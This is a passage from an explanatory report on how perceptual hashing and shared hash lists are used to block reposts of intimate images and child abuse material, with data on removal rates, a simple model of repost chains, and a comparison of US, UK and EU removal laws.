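Kazempourradi and colleagues tested whether a reconstruction can identify the original picture. They rebuilt thumbnails of 5,000 product photographs and used each to search for its original. With thumbnails rebuilt from PDQ hashes, the search succeeded for 0.2 per cent, or about 10 photographs, where guessing would find one. With thumbnails rebuilt from the longer descriptions that neural networks produce, it succeeded for up to 1.9 per cent. These results suggest that a PDQ hash reveals a rough impression of a picture, which is more than the services admit, but will seldom identify it.

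Hawkes and colleagues advise people to hash an image only if they are sure it is online or have serious reason to think that someone will soon post it on a participating platform. The hash adds very little risk for the woman in the example, whose photograph strangers can already see, but it creates a new trace for someone with a private picture that nobody else has.

The researchers propose private set intersection as a technical remedy. This cryptographic procedure lets two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. A platform would learn a hash only if it already held a matching image. No existing version suited the task of comparing a few reported hashes with billions of stored ones through a third party, and the researchers left the design to future work. Standard versions also find only identical entries, while perceptual matching has to allow for a few differing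 bits.

The system that Singhi and colleagues designed for DinoHash allows for small differences between hashes. It encrypts the hashes and counts the differing bits without decrypting them, and several organisations must cooperate to read the result. A simpler option is to scramble each hash with a secret key. In tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues, an attacker with the wrong key did no better than chance at identifying pictures, but one with the right key could still identify some. Every platform that computes its own hashes for a shared list would need that key.

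### New images of the same person

Suppose the former partner now uses an AI model to generate a sexual image of the woman. The hash of the old photograph will not match it, because about half of the 256 PDQ bits will differ, as they would for a second photograph of her in another pose and another room. The software is working correctly, since the new image is not a copy of anything on the list.

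Learned hashes would probably not help much in matching different pictures of the same person either. Kazempourradi and colleagues compared 1,000 product photographs with other photographs of the same products. SSCD matched them most often, but in only 0.7 per cent of cases. A threshold loose enough to match different pictures of one woman would also match her pictures with those of many other people.

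Adding an AI-generated image's hash to the list helps only with copies of that image, and whoever made it can generate another in seconds. Singhi and colleagues suggest that companies offering image generators should register a hash of everything their systems produce. A platform could then use the hash to trace an upload to the generator it came from, but not to identify the person it depicts. Images made with a model running on a home computer would not be registered.

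For images on no list, platforms can use classifiers, programs that judge what a picture contains instead of comparing it with known images. One kind estimates whether a picture is AI-generated. Singhi and colleagues use one as a fallback. They note that many of these detectors do badly on pictures from generators they were not trained on, and that resizing and compression can destroy the traces they look for. They had better results with detectors built on general-purpose networks trained on both pictures and text. Even a perfect detector would not show whether a picture is harmful, since most generated pictures are innocent and many intimate images are real photographs.

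Another kind of classifier looks for nudity. It could flag the new image without any list, but it would also flag pictures that adults willingly post of themselves, because consent isn't visible in an image. A classifier that wrongly flagged one upload in a thousand would also produce a million wrong flags a day on the platform with a billion daily uploads. *Bugs in our Pockets* points out that attackers can also alter images to get past classifiers.

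Comparing faces could help identify who a picture shows, which hashes don't do. A platform would need a reference picture of the woman's face and would have to scan the faces of everyone in its users' uploads. A match would still not show whether she had agreed to the picture, so somebody would have to ask her, or she would have to find it and report it herself.

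## Does checking uploads against shared lists stop copies from spreading?

Matching software recognises most unedited copies of a listed photograph, but only on services that run it, and people can post the photograph elsewhere. Whether shared lists reduce the number of copies in circulation therefore depends on how uploaders and companies behave, as well as on the quality of the hash. Few companies publish figures that help answer this question, though Facebook did after an attack in New Zealand in 2019.

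### The Christchurch video

In March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch and broadcast the killings live on Facebook for 17 minutes. *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) gives the company's account of what followed. The video had fewer than 200 views during the broadcast and about 4,000 before Facebook removed it. A user first reported it 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Before Facebook knew about the video, someone on the forum 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site.

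Facebook hashed the original video of the Christchurch shooting and set its software to remove similar videos automatically. In the first 24 hours it removed about 1.5 million copies, more than 1.2 million of them at upload, before anyone could watch them. Just Security's *Sizing Up Facebook's New Disclosures About the Christchurch Shooting* also notes the other 300,000 or so, which got past the check at an average of about 200 a minute. Facebook took those down later.

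The software had trouble with altered versions, especially screen recordings, so Facebook began matching the sound as well. Facebook gave other companies more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video through the shared database of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism.

These figures suggest that the check stopped 80 per cent of copies, but the 1.5 million includes only copies that Facebook found. If others stayed up unnoticed, the true share was lower. The figures also don't show how many people tried to upload the video, since anyone whose upload failed could try again. Conditions were also unusually favourable for matching. Facebook had staff working on this one video around the clock, and it treated every post praising or supporting the attack as a breach of its rules. An intimate photograph of someone who is not famous gets far less attention.

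### Files that return to the same company

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Project Arachnid* (2021) measured how often images of abused children come back. The Centre's program of the same name searches the open web for known images. When it finds one, it sends a removal notice to the company best placed to act, usually a host, every 24 hours until the image is gone. Between 2018 and 2020 the Centre requested the removal of 449,070 images and videos for which it calculated a rate of return. It had already flagged 215,709 of these (48 per cent) to the same company at a different web address.

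The Centre counted only files with identical SHA-1 hashes. SHA-1 is an exact hash, like MD5, so even the simplest check could have recognised all of these files, and the weaknesses of perceptual hashing do not explain why they kept circulating. Some of the companies apparently did not check uploads at all, some disputed that an image showed a child, and some only rent out servers and may be unable to see what their customers store.

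The share of repeats rose from 20.7 per cent in 2018 to 54.9 per cent in 2020. Part of this rise occurred because the Centre's record of past notices grows every year, and a longer record makes a repeat more likely. Some repeats may also be copies that were already at the second address when the Centre sent its first notice. But the count leaves out every edited copy, so the Centre calls its figures conservative.

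Companies that removed files quickly did not necessarily keep them off.

| Company | Time by which 90% of files were gone | Share of files flagged to it before |
|---|---|---|
| ImageBam | 1 day | 3.2% |
| Imagevenue | 1 day | 87.5% |
| NFOrce Entertainment | 70 days | 5.9% |
| Serverel | 60 days | 93.5% |

Imagevenue, an image-hosting site, met nearly every removal request within a day, yet most of the requests concerned files it had hosted before. The Centre warns against ranking companies by repeat rates, because a site whose users mostly post new material will have few repeats even if it doesn't check uploads. But Imagevenue's record shows why a company's removal times, the figures it is most likely to advertise, are a poor guide to whether the same file will return.

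The rate of return also differed by age, at 73.1 per cent for abuse images of older adolescents and 46.0 per cent for those of younger children. The Centre suspects that companies are less willing to add a picture to their block lists when the person in it could pass for an adult. If so, intimate images of adults probably return at least as often, since a company can always assume that the person consented.

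A host can check every upload against a shared list and still miss known images if they are inside encrypted archives. According to the Centre, people who trade abuse images often pack hundreds of them into an encrypted archive, upload it to a free file-hosting service, and post the link and password on a forum elsewhere. The host can compare only the archive itself with the list, and repacking the same images with a new password changes the archive's exact hash. This method accounted for the largest volume of material that Project Arachnid detected. One French service, run by the telecommunications company Free, hosted more than 18,000 archives containing nearly 1.1 million files.

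More recent American figures also show heavy repetition. Companies report suspected child exploitation to NCMEC's CyberTipline. In NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, only 48 per cent of the 29.4 million reported images and 28 per cent of the 26.3 million videos were unique. Images of one child have appeared in submissions more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. The report's percentages probably overstate how much circulating material is old, because hash matching can find only files that somebody has already listed.

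### Reporting the same photograph again

Each time a picture is reposted, the person in it has to report it again. One of the 13 people interviewed by Qiwei and colleagues had lost intimate photographs in a Snapchat breach and was asking Google to remove links to the sites that had posted them. The participant completed the form four to six times, roughly every 48 to 72 hours, because the sites noticed each removal and reposted the photographs. The participant had deleted the originals, and so first had to find the photographs on those sites and take screenshots.

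Hash matching would not have helped much here, because it depends on the host wanting to keep the file out, and these sites were themselves reposting the photographs. *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a history of digital sexual violence in South Korea, describes a more elaborate version of the problem. People whose images had appeared on the country's file-sharing services, known as webhards, paid specialist companies to delete them. A 2018 police investigation found that many of these companies were secretly linked to the webhards, and often the same people owned both. These companies could ignore a new upload of a deleted video and then charge the victim to remove it again.

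Mainstream services also vary in what they check. A participant whose photograph had spread from Tumblr learned that Tumblr used hashes to find child sexual abuse material but not intimate images of adults. Another participant reported an impersonation account on Instagram every day until it came down, and asked 10 to 15 friends to report it too.

Most of the 13 participants eventually stopped reporting, after anywhere from several hours to two or three years. Two were still reporting when Qiwei and colleagues interviewed them. Some participants had deliberately stopped looking for copies, so an end to reporting does not mean that the copies were gone.

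### When does a chain of reposts die out?

A simple model shows how much depends on the number of uploads that services check. The values here are invented for illustration. Suppose that each copy visible online leads to r new attempts to post it. A share c of those attempts goes to services that check the list, and the software there recognises and blocks a share m of them. On average, each visible copy then leads to R further visible copies, where

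R = r(1 − cm)

R is the average number of reposts each copy leads to. The chain of reposts grows if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1, because each round is then smaller than the last. Epidemiologists reason the same way about infections.

Let r = 3 and m = 0.9. If 80 per cent of attempts go to services that check, R = 3 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.84. If 60 per cent go to such services, R = 3 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.9) = 1.38. The table starts from 100 visible copies and gives the number of new ones in later rounds.

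| Attempts on services that check | R | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 | 84 | 42 | 17 |
| 60% | 1.38 | 138 | 500 | 2,505 |
| None | 3 | 300 | 24,300 | 5.9 million |

With these values, copies eventually stop spreading if services that check uploads receive more than about 74 per cent of upload attempts. Near that threshold, one large service's participation can determine whether the spread grows or declines. Well below it, adding another service slows the spread but doesn't end it.

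Better coverage cannot fully make up for poor recognition. If the software recognised only half of the copies, R would be 1.5 even if every service checked. PDQ recognised about half of the edited images in the benchmark described earlier. It probably does better on real reposts, but checks against a list that identifies videos only by MD5 could easily miss more than half of the copies. Facebook's check caught at most about 80 per cent of the Christchurch copies. With m = 0.8 and r = 3, the chain would shrink only if at least 83 per cent of attempts went to services that check.

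Private copies can start the chain again after it has died out. Suppose R is 0.84 and every month two people post the photograph from their phones. Each of those uploads leads on average to 0.84 more, which lead to 0.84² more, and so on, for a total of

1 / (1 − 0.84) = 6.25

Two new uploads a month from private copies therefore lead to a total of about 12.5 uploads a month, for as long as private copies keep resurfacing. If 90 per cent of attempts were made on services that check the lists, instead of 80 per cent, R would drop to 0.57 and the total to fewer than five a month. Even if every repost failed, the two uploads a month from private copies would continue. The woman whose former partner still has her photograph may therefore face new uploads indefinitely, even if each one leads to few reposts.

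The model also leaves out people who try another service after one blocks their upload. If a quarter of the blocked uploads end up on services that don't check, R rises from 0.84 to 1.38, the same as if coverage fell from 80 to 60 per cent. Some movement of this kind is likely. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that communities often respond to restrictions by moving to platforms with weaker moderation. One study it cites traces the rise of the website MrDeepfakes after Reddit closed its deepfakes forum.

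In reality r varies too. A photograph that interests only a few acquaintances may have an r below 1 and stop spreading without any check, while a photograph of a celebrity may have a much higher r. Slow removal raises r because more people see each copy and can save it. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of sexual images that people made with an AI system on X, cites an earlier audit of the site's reporting forms, in which X promptly removed images reported for copyright infringement but left those reported as non-consensual nudity online throughout the three-week test.

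### The main lists

The organisations that run shared lists publish how many hashes they hold and sometimes how many companies use them, but rarely how many copies those companies find.

StopNCII.org, the service for adults, is the largest of the programmes that take hashes directly from the people depicted. In November 2025 the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* reported 2 million images from over 785,000 cases, 97 per cent more images than a year before. SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect Over 1,000,000 Images Online*, which announced the previous milestone, explains that the number refers to hashes people have created. The images counted as "protected" may therefore include some that never appeared online and others on sites that have never received the list.

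SWGfL named 12 existing partners in its announcement, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Reddit, Snap, Pornhub, OnlyFans and the search engine Bing. Bitly, which shortens web links, and Resolver, which supplies image matching to other companies, were joining at the time. Bluesky, F2F.com and SafetyKit followed a year later. That makes 17 partners if none left, though Meta owns three of them. Neither announcement includes the number of matches. Reddit said its own analysis showed that StopNCII.org's hashes had broadened its detection and reduced users' exposure to intimate images shared without consent, but it gave no figures.

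Take It Down, NCMEC's equivalent for images of people under 18, received more than 130,000 submissions in 2025, covering over 273,000 images and videos. According to NCMEC's report, platforms take part voluntarily, but the report doesn't include how many do or what they found.

NCMEC keeps a separate list of hashes for CSAM files that its staff have reviewed at least three times. At the end of 2025, 78 companies had access to more than 12.1 million of these hashes. More than 2,000 companies are registered to report to the CyberTipline, and just over 300 did so that year. Shehan (2026), testifying for NCMEC before a US Senate committee, pointed out that US law requires companies to report abuse they know about but does not require them to look for it.

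According to the IWF's *All-time hash data*, its list held 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025, of which only 175,011 were for videos. The IWF had added 317,101 hashes during the year. Fifty-four of its members subscribed to the list. The IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists* puts total membership at more than 200, but not all members need hashes. DNSFilter, for example, blocks web pages for its customers and has more use for lists of addresses.

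Image Intercept, which the IWF launched in 2025, gives smaller companies that do not fit its membership model access to the same list. One of them, the image host Zupimages, had previously faced suspensions by the authorities over CSAM. The IWF's publication *Image Intercept* is unusual in giving both the number of files checked and the number of matches. In 2025 the tool compared 12,607,541 images and videos with the list and found 16,339 confirmed matches, or about one in 770 files.

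| Programme | Whose images | Hashes | Services taking part | Matches published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StopNCII.org | Adults | About 2 million | 17 names announced by late 2025 | None |
| Take It Down | People under 18 at the time | Over 273,000 images and videos submitted in 2025 | Not stated | None |
| NCMEC's CSAM list | Children | Over 12.1 million | 78 | None |
| IWF Hash List | Children | 3.2 million | 54 | None |
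| IWF Image Intercept | Children | Uses the IWF Hash List | Not stated | 16,339 in 2025 |

The hash totals should not be added together, because the same image can be on several lists. The number of services is also a poor guide to c, the share of upload attempts that go to services that check, because one service with a billion users may receive more attempts than a thousand small forums. Five companies sent more than three-quarters of company reports to the CyberTipline in 2025, so a few participants could cover most upload attempts. But companies that look harder also report more, and a forum that never checks may host many such files without appearing in the figures. Coverage may improve as more services have to check. The IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* reports that new British rules extend hash matching for CSAM to more sites, including pornography services.

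### What a match count leaves out

Image Intercept's 16,339 matches are evidence that matching finds abuse images on sites that might otherwise have missed them. The matches do not measure how much the tool has reduced circulation of this material, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. Some of the uploads might have come down the next day after a complaint, while others might have stayed up for years and led to thousands more.

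A change in the number of matches is just as hard to interpret. Matches increase when people post more copies, but also when another site adopts the tool or the list gets longer. They can fall because uploaders are deterred, move to another site or start cropping their pictures. The IWF says the proportion of matches depends on which sites use Image Intercept, and its *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* warns against treating its findings as a measure of global prevalence.

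One person can also produce many matches, whether by trying to upload the same file ten times or by storing a collection of hundreds. In 2025 the storage service Amazon Photos reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts, an average of about seven per account. Without the number of accounts, a reader could not tell whether the images came from thousands of people or from a handful.

Some counts also contain many errors. Before training its AI models, Amazon scanned billions of publicly available files for known CSAM and reported 1,098,047 possible instances to NCMEC in 2025. Its reviewers later confirmed only 4,376 and judged the other 99.6 per cent to be false positives. Amazon retracted the false reports, but NCMEC's published total of 21.3 million reports for the year still includes more than 1.1 million from Amazon about training data. Image Intercept's figure is more informative because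 it covers only confirmed matches.

The largest gap is the copying that these checks can't detect. Project Arachnid can't scan most social media or messaging services, and those services can't check files that are encrypted before they arrive. Sites that don't use a list produce no matches. If every uploader moved from participating services to an encrypted group, the published figures would fall to zero while the number of copies stayed the same.

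The woman faces the same uncertainty if her case page on StopNCII.org never shows a match. Perhaps nobody has tried to post her photograph. Somebody may also have posted a cropped version that the software did not recognise, or used a site that does not check uploads against the list.

### Which data would measure the effect?

To estimate a list's effect, researchers would need to compare uploads with and without the check. Withholding protection at random from people who have asked for it would be hard to justify, but services join the lists at different times, and researchers could use those differences instead. When Bluesky joined StopNCII.org, the list already contained about 2 million hashes. Bluesky could check its stored uploads from the months before it joined against these hashes, then count how many listed images became visible in the months after. A similar service that had not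 yet joined could do the same count without blocking anything extra, to show whether the number was changing anyway.

To judge whether the check works, researchers would need services to publish more than the total number of matches. They would need to know how many uploads the software checked, how many accounts and different listed images were behind the matches, and how many matches reviewers confirmed. They would also need the number of views each copy received before removal to see whether the check had reduced exposure. To estimate how many copies the check misses, a service could recheck a random sample of its uploads with a slower, more accurate method, such as a learned hash followed by human review.

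Data from participating services cannot show whether uploaders have moved elsewhere. Finding out requires an outside observer who looks for the same images on many sites, whether or not the sites cooperate, as the Canadian Centre's Project Arachnid does for abuse images. The Centre also offers companies a free tool, Shield, for checking uploads against its hashes. If it published how often removed images reappeared on each company's service before and after adopting Shield, alongside the same figures for similar companies that did not adopt it, readers could see how much upload checks reduce repeats. It could also track whether the same files became more common on other sites.

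A crawler could search for adults' photographs in the same way if it had StopNCII.org's hashes. StopNCII.org would have to give the list to one more organisation, and people submitted their hashes to have their images blocked, not to take part in a study. It could ask people for consent when they open a case.

Crawlers can't enter encrypted chats, so researchers would have to ask the people affected. Researchers could regularly survey people who have hashed an image about whether it has reappeared, where, and how they found out. StopNCII.org's case page would be a convenient place for the survey. The survey would still miss copies that the person in the picture never hears about.

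## What does the law require platforms to do about copies?

Most companies that check uploads against hash lists began doing so voluntarily, but since 2026 the law has left them less choice. In the United States, a platform that receives a valid report of an intimate image has 48 hours to remove it and must also look for copies. In the United Kingdom, the regulator expects many services to check uploads against a hash list, even if nobody has reported an image to them. In the European Union, a court that has ruled material illegal can order a platform to find copies of it.

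### Do platforms respond to legal pressure?

Before the American law took effect, a woman whose photograph appeared on X could report it under X's own rule against non-consensual nudity or, if she had taken the photograph herself, send a copyright notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The DMCA is a US law that requires platforms to remove infringing material promptly. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the audit mentioned earlier, compared the two routes.

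The researchers generated nude images of five women who do not exist, and used facial recognition and reverse image searches to make sure that none resembled a real person. They posted all five images from each of ten new accounts. They then reported the 25 posts from five of the accounts as copyright infringement and the other 25 as non-consensual nudity.

X removed every image in the copyright group within 25 hours and temporarily suspended the accounts. It removed no images in the nudity group during the 21 days of the study and took no action against those accounts.

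X tended to remove all the copies of one image within minutes of each other, so the 50 posts were not independent tests. But even if each account is counted as one test, X acted against all five accounts in one group and none of the five in the other. If the reporting route made no difference, the probability of this split would be 1 in 252.

The cause of the difference is less clear, because the two reporting procedures differed in more than their legal basis. The copyright form asked for a street address, a link to the original and a longer legal statement, while the nudity form asked for official identification. The study also covered only one platform and used only images of young white women. Its posts averaged about eight views each, and X might treat a widely shared photograph differently.

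Copyright law is also a poor substitute for a law about intimate images. The copyright normally belongs to whoever took the photograph, who may be the former partner. X also passes the name and street address on a copyright notice to the person who posted the image. In a preliminary test, Li and colleagues filed a copyright notice against one of two identical posts, and X left the other up even when the same account had posted both.

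### United States: "known identical copies"

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) created a removal procedure for intimate images, regardless of who took them. It also covers AI-generated images that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has enforced the procedure since 19 May 2026. The Act is separate from NCMEC's similarly named Take It Down service.

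The Act applies to websites and apps that are open to the public and mainly carry material from their users, including messages. It also applies to sites that regularly publish NCII. It excludes email, broadband providers and most sites that choose their own content.

A valid request must be in writing and include

- a signature from the person in the image or someone she has authorised,
- enough information for the platform to find the image,
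- a short statement that she believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, and
- contact details.

The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and "make reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies".

The Act does not define "identical". If the word means byte-identical, the duty does not cover a copy that the former partner re-saved in another format. If it means that the picture looks the same, the duty covers the re-saved copy, and the platform needs a perceptual hash to find it. A cropped version with another site's logo in the corner is hard to call identical on either reading.

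"Known" is also ambiguous. It could mean only copies the platform has already noticed, in which case the platform would hardly have to look for any. The FTC reads the word more broadly in its guide for businesses, which says that platforms must find duplicates and that people do not have to report each one. But the FTC does not explain how similar a duplicate has to be, and a court could read the Act differently. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide to the Act, lists this duty among the points that remain uncertain.

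The duty also seems to cover only copies that are already online when the request arrives. If somebody uploads the photograph again a month later, the woman would need to send a new request. The FTC encourages platforms to hash what they remove, so that it cannot reappear, and to share the hashes with StopNCII.org or, for images of minors, with NCMEC, but the Act does not require either step.

A request to one company does not cover other companies' sites either. Qiwei Li, who led the X audit, says in Hindi's *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (2026) that the law leaves survivors with the burden of repeated reporting.

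### What has the FTC done so far?

A platform that breaks the rules may have to pay up to $53,088 per violation, so ignoring ten requests could cost it $530,880 if each counts as one violation. But the Act penalises only a failure to "reasonably comply", so a platform that missed a copy despite a proper search would have a defence.

The FTC began enforcement with letters. A week before the deadline, its chairman reminded 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok, Reddit and X, of their obligations (FTC, 2026). Newsroom America reported on 20 May that the agency had also sent warnings to a dozen websites. In the template for these warnings, FTC staff say they have reason to believe the Act covers the recipient's site. In September, the FTC was still inviting complaints about platforms that had missed the 48-hour limit (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).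 It will probably take a contested case to settle what "identical" means.

Obstacles to reporting are easier to spot than a missed copy. The FTC advises platforms to make reporting easy for people without an account, since the Act protects them too. When the duty began, Indicator found in *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* that people had to log in to Bluesky to report an image there.

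The Act also makes it a crime to publish such images. Cole (2026) reports in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that a man received 15 years in prison for crimes that included real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence. A court that convicts someone of publishing an image under the Act must also order him to forfeit the material and any personal property he used to commit the offence. That could include the phone or computer that holds his private copies, but not copies that other people have saved.

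### United Kingdom: matching before anyone reports

Under the Online Safety Act 2023, services must take proportionate steps to keep illegal content away from their users. Ofcom's codes of practice recommend ways to do this, but a service may meet the duty in other ways.

Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) announced a recommendation to use hash matching for intimate images, with a list at least as good as StopNCII.org's. The recommendation came into force on 30 September 2026. According to Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), it applies to large services with a medium or high risk of intimate image abuse. It also applies to smaller high-risk services if they are mainly for pornography, have more than 700,000 monthly users in the UK, or let people store and share files.

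These services should use perceptual hashes, so the recommendation covers re-saved copies and any edited copies the software can recognise. They should check new uploads before users can see them or as soon as practicable afterwards, and check everything they already store within a reasonable time. The woman can therefore hash her photograph once and have it blocked on services she has never heard of.

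The recommendation lets a service use exact hashes for videos if its hash list does not allow perceptual matching for them. A service that relies on StopNCII.org's MD5 hashes could therefore follow the recommendation and still miss altered videos. The recommendation also covers only publicly shared content, not private messages.

Ofcom also tries to prevent wrongful removals. The code distinguishes verified hashes, which come from images that someone has confirmed to be intimate image abuse, from unverified ones. Hashes that people submit through StopNCII.org arrive unverified. The first time an upload matches an unverified hash, the service should review it. If the hash came from a harmless news photograph, the service should try to have it taken off the list. Otherwise, the service may remove later matches automatically if it has enough confidence in its software. Services should also review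 their match thresholds at least every six months and record how they chose them.

Ofcom has begun to enforce these measures. Its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) reports that by late October 2026 the regulator had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two unnamed pornography services. Several services were adopting StopNCII.org's system. On 16 November, Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) announced stronger rules for CSAM, for which services already had to use hash matching.

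### The British 48-hour rule

The UK Parliament has also passed a removal deadline like the American one, in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. The government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) describes the duty as covering the reported image and any content that is "the same, or substantially the same". A re-saved copy would clearly qualify, and a lightly cropped one probably would too.

The clause itself is more cautious. In the version that the House of Lords considered on 16 April, published in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), the duty covers other content "identified by the provider" as the same or substantially the same. The duty is to run systems "designed to take down" such content. A platform that never looks for copies might argue that it has identified none, but without a way to find them it would struggle to show that it had such a system. Services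 that follow Ofcom's hash-matching recommendation will be able to find copies anyway.

Executives could personally face fines or imprisonment if Ofcom orders their company to remove an intimate image and they fail to do so without a reasonable excuse, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026).

The deadline may not bind platforms yet. UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) became law on 29 April 2026, but in August its official text still marked some provisions as not yet in force.

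### European Union: copies that a court has described

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, sets no fixed deadline for removing an intimate image. A host that learns of illegal content must act promptly or risk liability for it. A person who reports content normally must give its exact location, so a report about one post does not by itself oblige the host to search for other copies. The law also bars governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything their users post.

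A court order can go further. Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian politician, sued Facebook over a user's post that the Austrian courts considered defamatory. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a national court may order a host to remove identical posts, no matter who uploads them. The order may also cover "equivalent" posts, which convey essentially the same message in slightly different words. EU law does not prevent the national court from applying the order worldwide, within the limits of international law.

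To find copies of one post, software may have to compare it with everything on the platform, which looks a lot like general monitoring. The Court distinguishes the two by what the host is looking for. The order must describe the illegal content specifically, and equivalent posts must be so similar to it that the host can recognise them with software, without having to make a new judgment about each one.

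That case concerned words, and it is less certain how it applies to altered pictures. Its reasoning fits a re-saved photograph well, since a perceptual hash can recognise the copy without anyone reconsidering whether it is illegal. It does not fit a new AI-generated image of the same woman, because someone would have to look at the image and decide whether it is illegal. She would also have to go to court first, while people continued to share the photograph.

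### One photograph under four rules

The following table applies these rules to copies of the woman's photograph. It assumes that she has made a valid report or obtained a court order, and that the photograph's hash is on the list that British services use. Several answers are interpretations of wording that courts have not yet tested.

| Copy | US Act | UK hash matching | UK 48-hour rule | EU court order |
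|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same file in another public post | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the platform identifies it | Yes |
| Re-saved in another format | Unclear | Yes, if the hashes match | Yes, if the platform identifies it | Probably |
| Cropped, with a logo added | Probably not | Only if the hashes match | Possibly, if the platform identifies it | Only if software can recognise it |
| Uploaded again a month later | Needs a new request | Yes | Probably needs a new report | Yes, if the order covers future posts |
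| Sent in a private message | Only if the platform can find it | No | Unclear | Depends on the order |
| Posted on another company's site | Needs a separate request | Yes, if that site also checks | Needs a separate report | Needs a separate order |

The American request is the quickest way to remove a post she has already found, even if she has no copy to hash. Hash matching works better against reposts.

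### Wrongful removals and false reports

A short deadline encourages platforms to remove images before checking whether they are unlawful. The American law adds to this pressure because it protects platforms that remove an image in good faith, even if it turns out to be lawful, but penalises those that wrongly leave one up.

A hypothetical example shows how strong the incentive could be. If the FTC imposed the maximum penalty for one in every 1,000 valid requests that a platform rejected, each rejection of a valid request would cost the platform about $53 on average. If keeping a lawful post were worth $1 to the platform, it would save money by removing any image with more than about a 2 per cent chance of being covered by the law. Platforms also care about their users and reputation, but few will spend much time defending a user's post.

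Li, quoted by Hindi, thinks that legal pressure is the part of the Act that could work, but warns that it may also lead platforms to remove other material. One risk is that the removal procedure lacks the criminal offence's exception for images of adults that are a matter of public concern. A politician could therefore ask platforms to take down an explicit photograph that he had sent to a member of staff, even if journalists had published it as evidence of harassment.

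False reports are a related problem. The removal procedure requires a signature and a statement of good faith, but it sets no penalty for lying and gives the person who posted the image no formal way to object. The X audit suggests that platforms may not check carefully who is asking. The copyright notices named fictional senders with randomly generated addresses, yet X removed all 25 images and suspended the accounts.

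Supporters of fast removal could reply that a platform can restore a lawful image it removed by mistake, but cannot recover the copies people saved while it investigated a genuine report. Stricter identity checks would also deter some of the people the law is meant to help, especially those who do not want to send identification to the site hosting their photograph.

British and European law offer more protection to the person whose post is removed. Under the British 48-hour rule, a platform need not remove an image if it considers that the rule does not cover the image or that the report came from neither the subject nor someone acting for her. The UK government can also change what a report must contain if people misuse the system. Ofcom's code provides for appeals and human review. In the EU, hosts must generally give reasons when they remove something, and online platforms must suspend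 processing notices from people who frequently submit clearly unfounded ones.

### Encrypted services and small sites

The American law covers messaging services and has no exception for end-to-end encryption, which prevents the company running a service from reading its users' messages. If the woman reports a picture that someone sent her, the company can act on that message. To find other copies, it would have to check pictures on users' phones before encryption, which would create the security problems described earlier. The words "reasonable" and "known" give the company a good argument that it does not have to do this. But the FTC lists messaging among the services covered and does not address encryption in its guide, so a cautious company might weaken its encryption or avoid introducing it.

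Britain's hash-matching measure threatens encryption less because it covers only public content, and only where matching is technically feasible. Ofcom considers instant messaging a particularly high-risk sector and has made it one focus of its enforcement programme, but the measure can reach a messaging app's public channels and not the private chats where much of the sharing may take place.

The American law is difficult for small sites in a different way, because it gives a volunteer-run forum the same 48 hours as Facebook, weekends included. It also applies to non-profit organisations. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, add that it is unclear how broadly the FTC will interpret "service", and advise organisations that offer a user forum only on the side to consider complying. For a forum with few images, though, complying may require little more than a reporting form and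 someone who checks it every day.

Hash matching takes more work, even with free software. Britain therefore exempts most small services, but not small pornography or file-sharing sites with a high risk of abuse. Exempting those would give uploaders an obvious place to go. Ofcom plans to help smaller services adopt the technology, but several have instead blocked visitors from the UK. People outside Britain may still be able to see the woman's photograph on those sites.

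## What does removal from search results change?

If a foreign site refuses to delete the woman's photograph, she can still ask search engines to remove it from their results, which does not require the site's cooperation. The photograph stays on the site, so how much delisting helps depends on whether people would otherwise have found it through search.

### How a page gets into search results

Google describes search as three stages, the first two of which happen before anyone types a query. First, programs called crawlers download pages, which they often find through links on pages already found. They cannot access some pages because the owner blocks crawlers or requires visitors to log in. Next, the search engine analyses the text, images and videos it has collected and stores the results in a large database called the index. When someone searches, the engine finds matching pages in the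 index and ranks them by relevance, which can depend on the searcher's location and language.

A search engine's index lists documents for each term, much like the index at the back of a book. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) points out that removing a result is fairly simple because the engine only refers to outside documents and can change or delete the entries that lead to them. The index can lag behind the web, so if the forum has deleted the photograph but Google still shows an old result, the woman can ask Google to refresh it.

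Search engines can suppress a result more or less broadly.

| What the engine suppresses | What changes for the woman | What people can still find with the same engine |
|---|---|---|
| A page, for searches that include her name | Searching for her name no longer brings up the forum page | The same page, by searching for other words on it |
| A page, for every search | The forum page no longer appears | Copies at other addresses |
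| Every image that matches hers | Copies disappear from the results wherever they are | Altered copies that the software does not recognise |

### The European right to delisting

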